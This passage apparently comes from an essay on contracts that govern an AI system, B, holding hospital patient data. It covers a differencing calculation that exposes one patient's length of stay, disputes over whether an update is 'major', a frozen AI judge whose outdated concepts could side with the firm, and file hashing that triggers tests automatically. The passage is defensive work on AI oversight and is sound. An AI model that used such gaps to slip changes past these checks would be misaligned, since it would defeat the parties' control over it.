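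$$40{,}000 \times 5 - 39{,}999 \times 4.998 \approx 85.$$

The missing patient stayed for about 85 days, so anyone who knows who left the group now knows something private about that person. Statisticians have long known about this problem, and the parties could prevent it by checking new outputs against everything B has already published. Other combinations may be dangerous in ways nobody has noticed yet. A newer model or an outside expert would have the best chance of finding them if asked to attack the agreement before each renewal.

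### Who decides whether an update is "major"?

The triggers also contain terms that need interpretation. Suppose the firm gives B a new tool for compressing files and calls the change routine maintenance, which the approved plan allows. The tool saves space by learning patterns from the files, so it now contains some of the patients' information. The hospital calls the change a major update.

The parties could define a major update as one that adds a new capability, but then they would disagree about "capability". They could ask the frozen judge, but its concept of a compression tool may be a program that shrinks files and remembers nothing, so it would probably side with the firm. The trigger should reveal when the judge's concepts are out of date, but here it depends on those concepts. Each further definition adds another term whose meaning an update could change, much as in Kripke's argument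 about using one rule to interpret another. Standard Chartered's third fallback had a similar defect, because it used LIBOR to define LIBOR's replacement.

Parties can stop this regress by ending the chain with a clause that needs very little interpretation, such as an expiry date or a freeze that either party can request by giving notice. The freeze may be part of the appeal of the loan clauses, because it lets either side object to an accounting change without first proving that the change is a major one.

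A hash can do the same job for changes that the hospital wouldn't otherwise notice. At signing, the parties list the files that make up B, including its prompts and tools. Any change to these files changes the hash and automatically starts the anchor tests and the comparison with the old B, so nobody has to decide whether the change is major. Most changes need only these checks, which take some computing and fresh test cases. The parties begin a full review only if the results cross the agreed threshold or one of them asks for it. If an outside company runs one of B's tools, the parties can't compute a hash for it, so they should repeat the tests at fixed intervals.

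The remaining disputes are about whether a trigger has occurred, and the simplest rule is to treat any such dispute as a trigger. The party that requested the review still pays if a named person later finds it unnecessary, so neither side gains much by requesting one without good reason. People can still argue about whether a notice arrived in time or whether a file belonged on the list, but they can settle these arguments without knowing what B means by a record.
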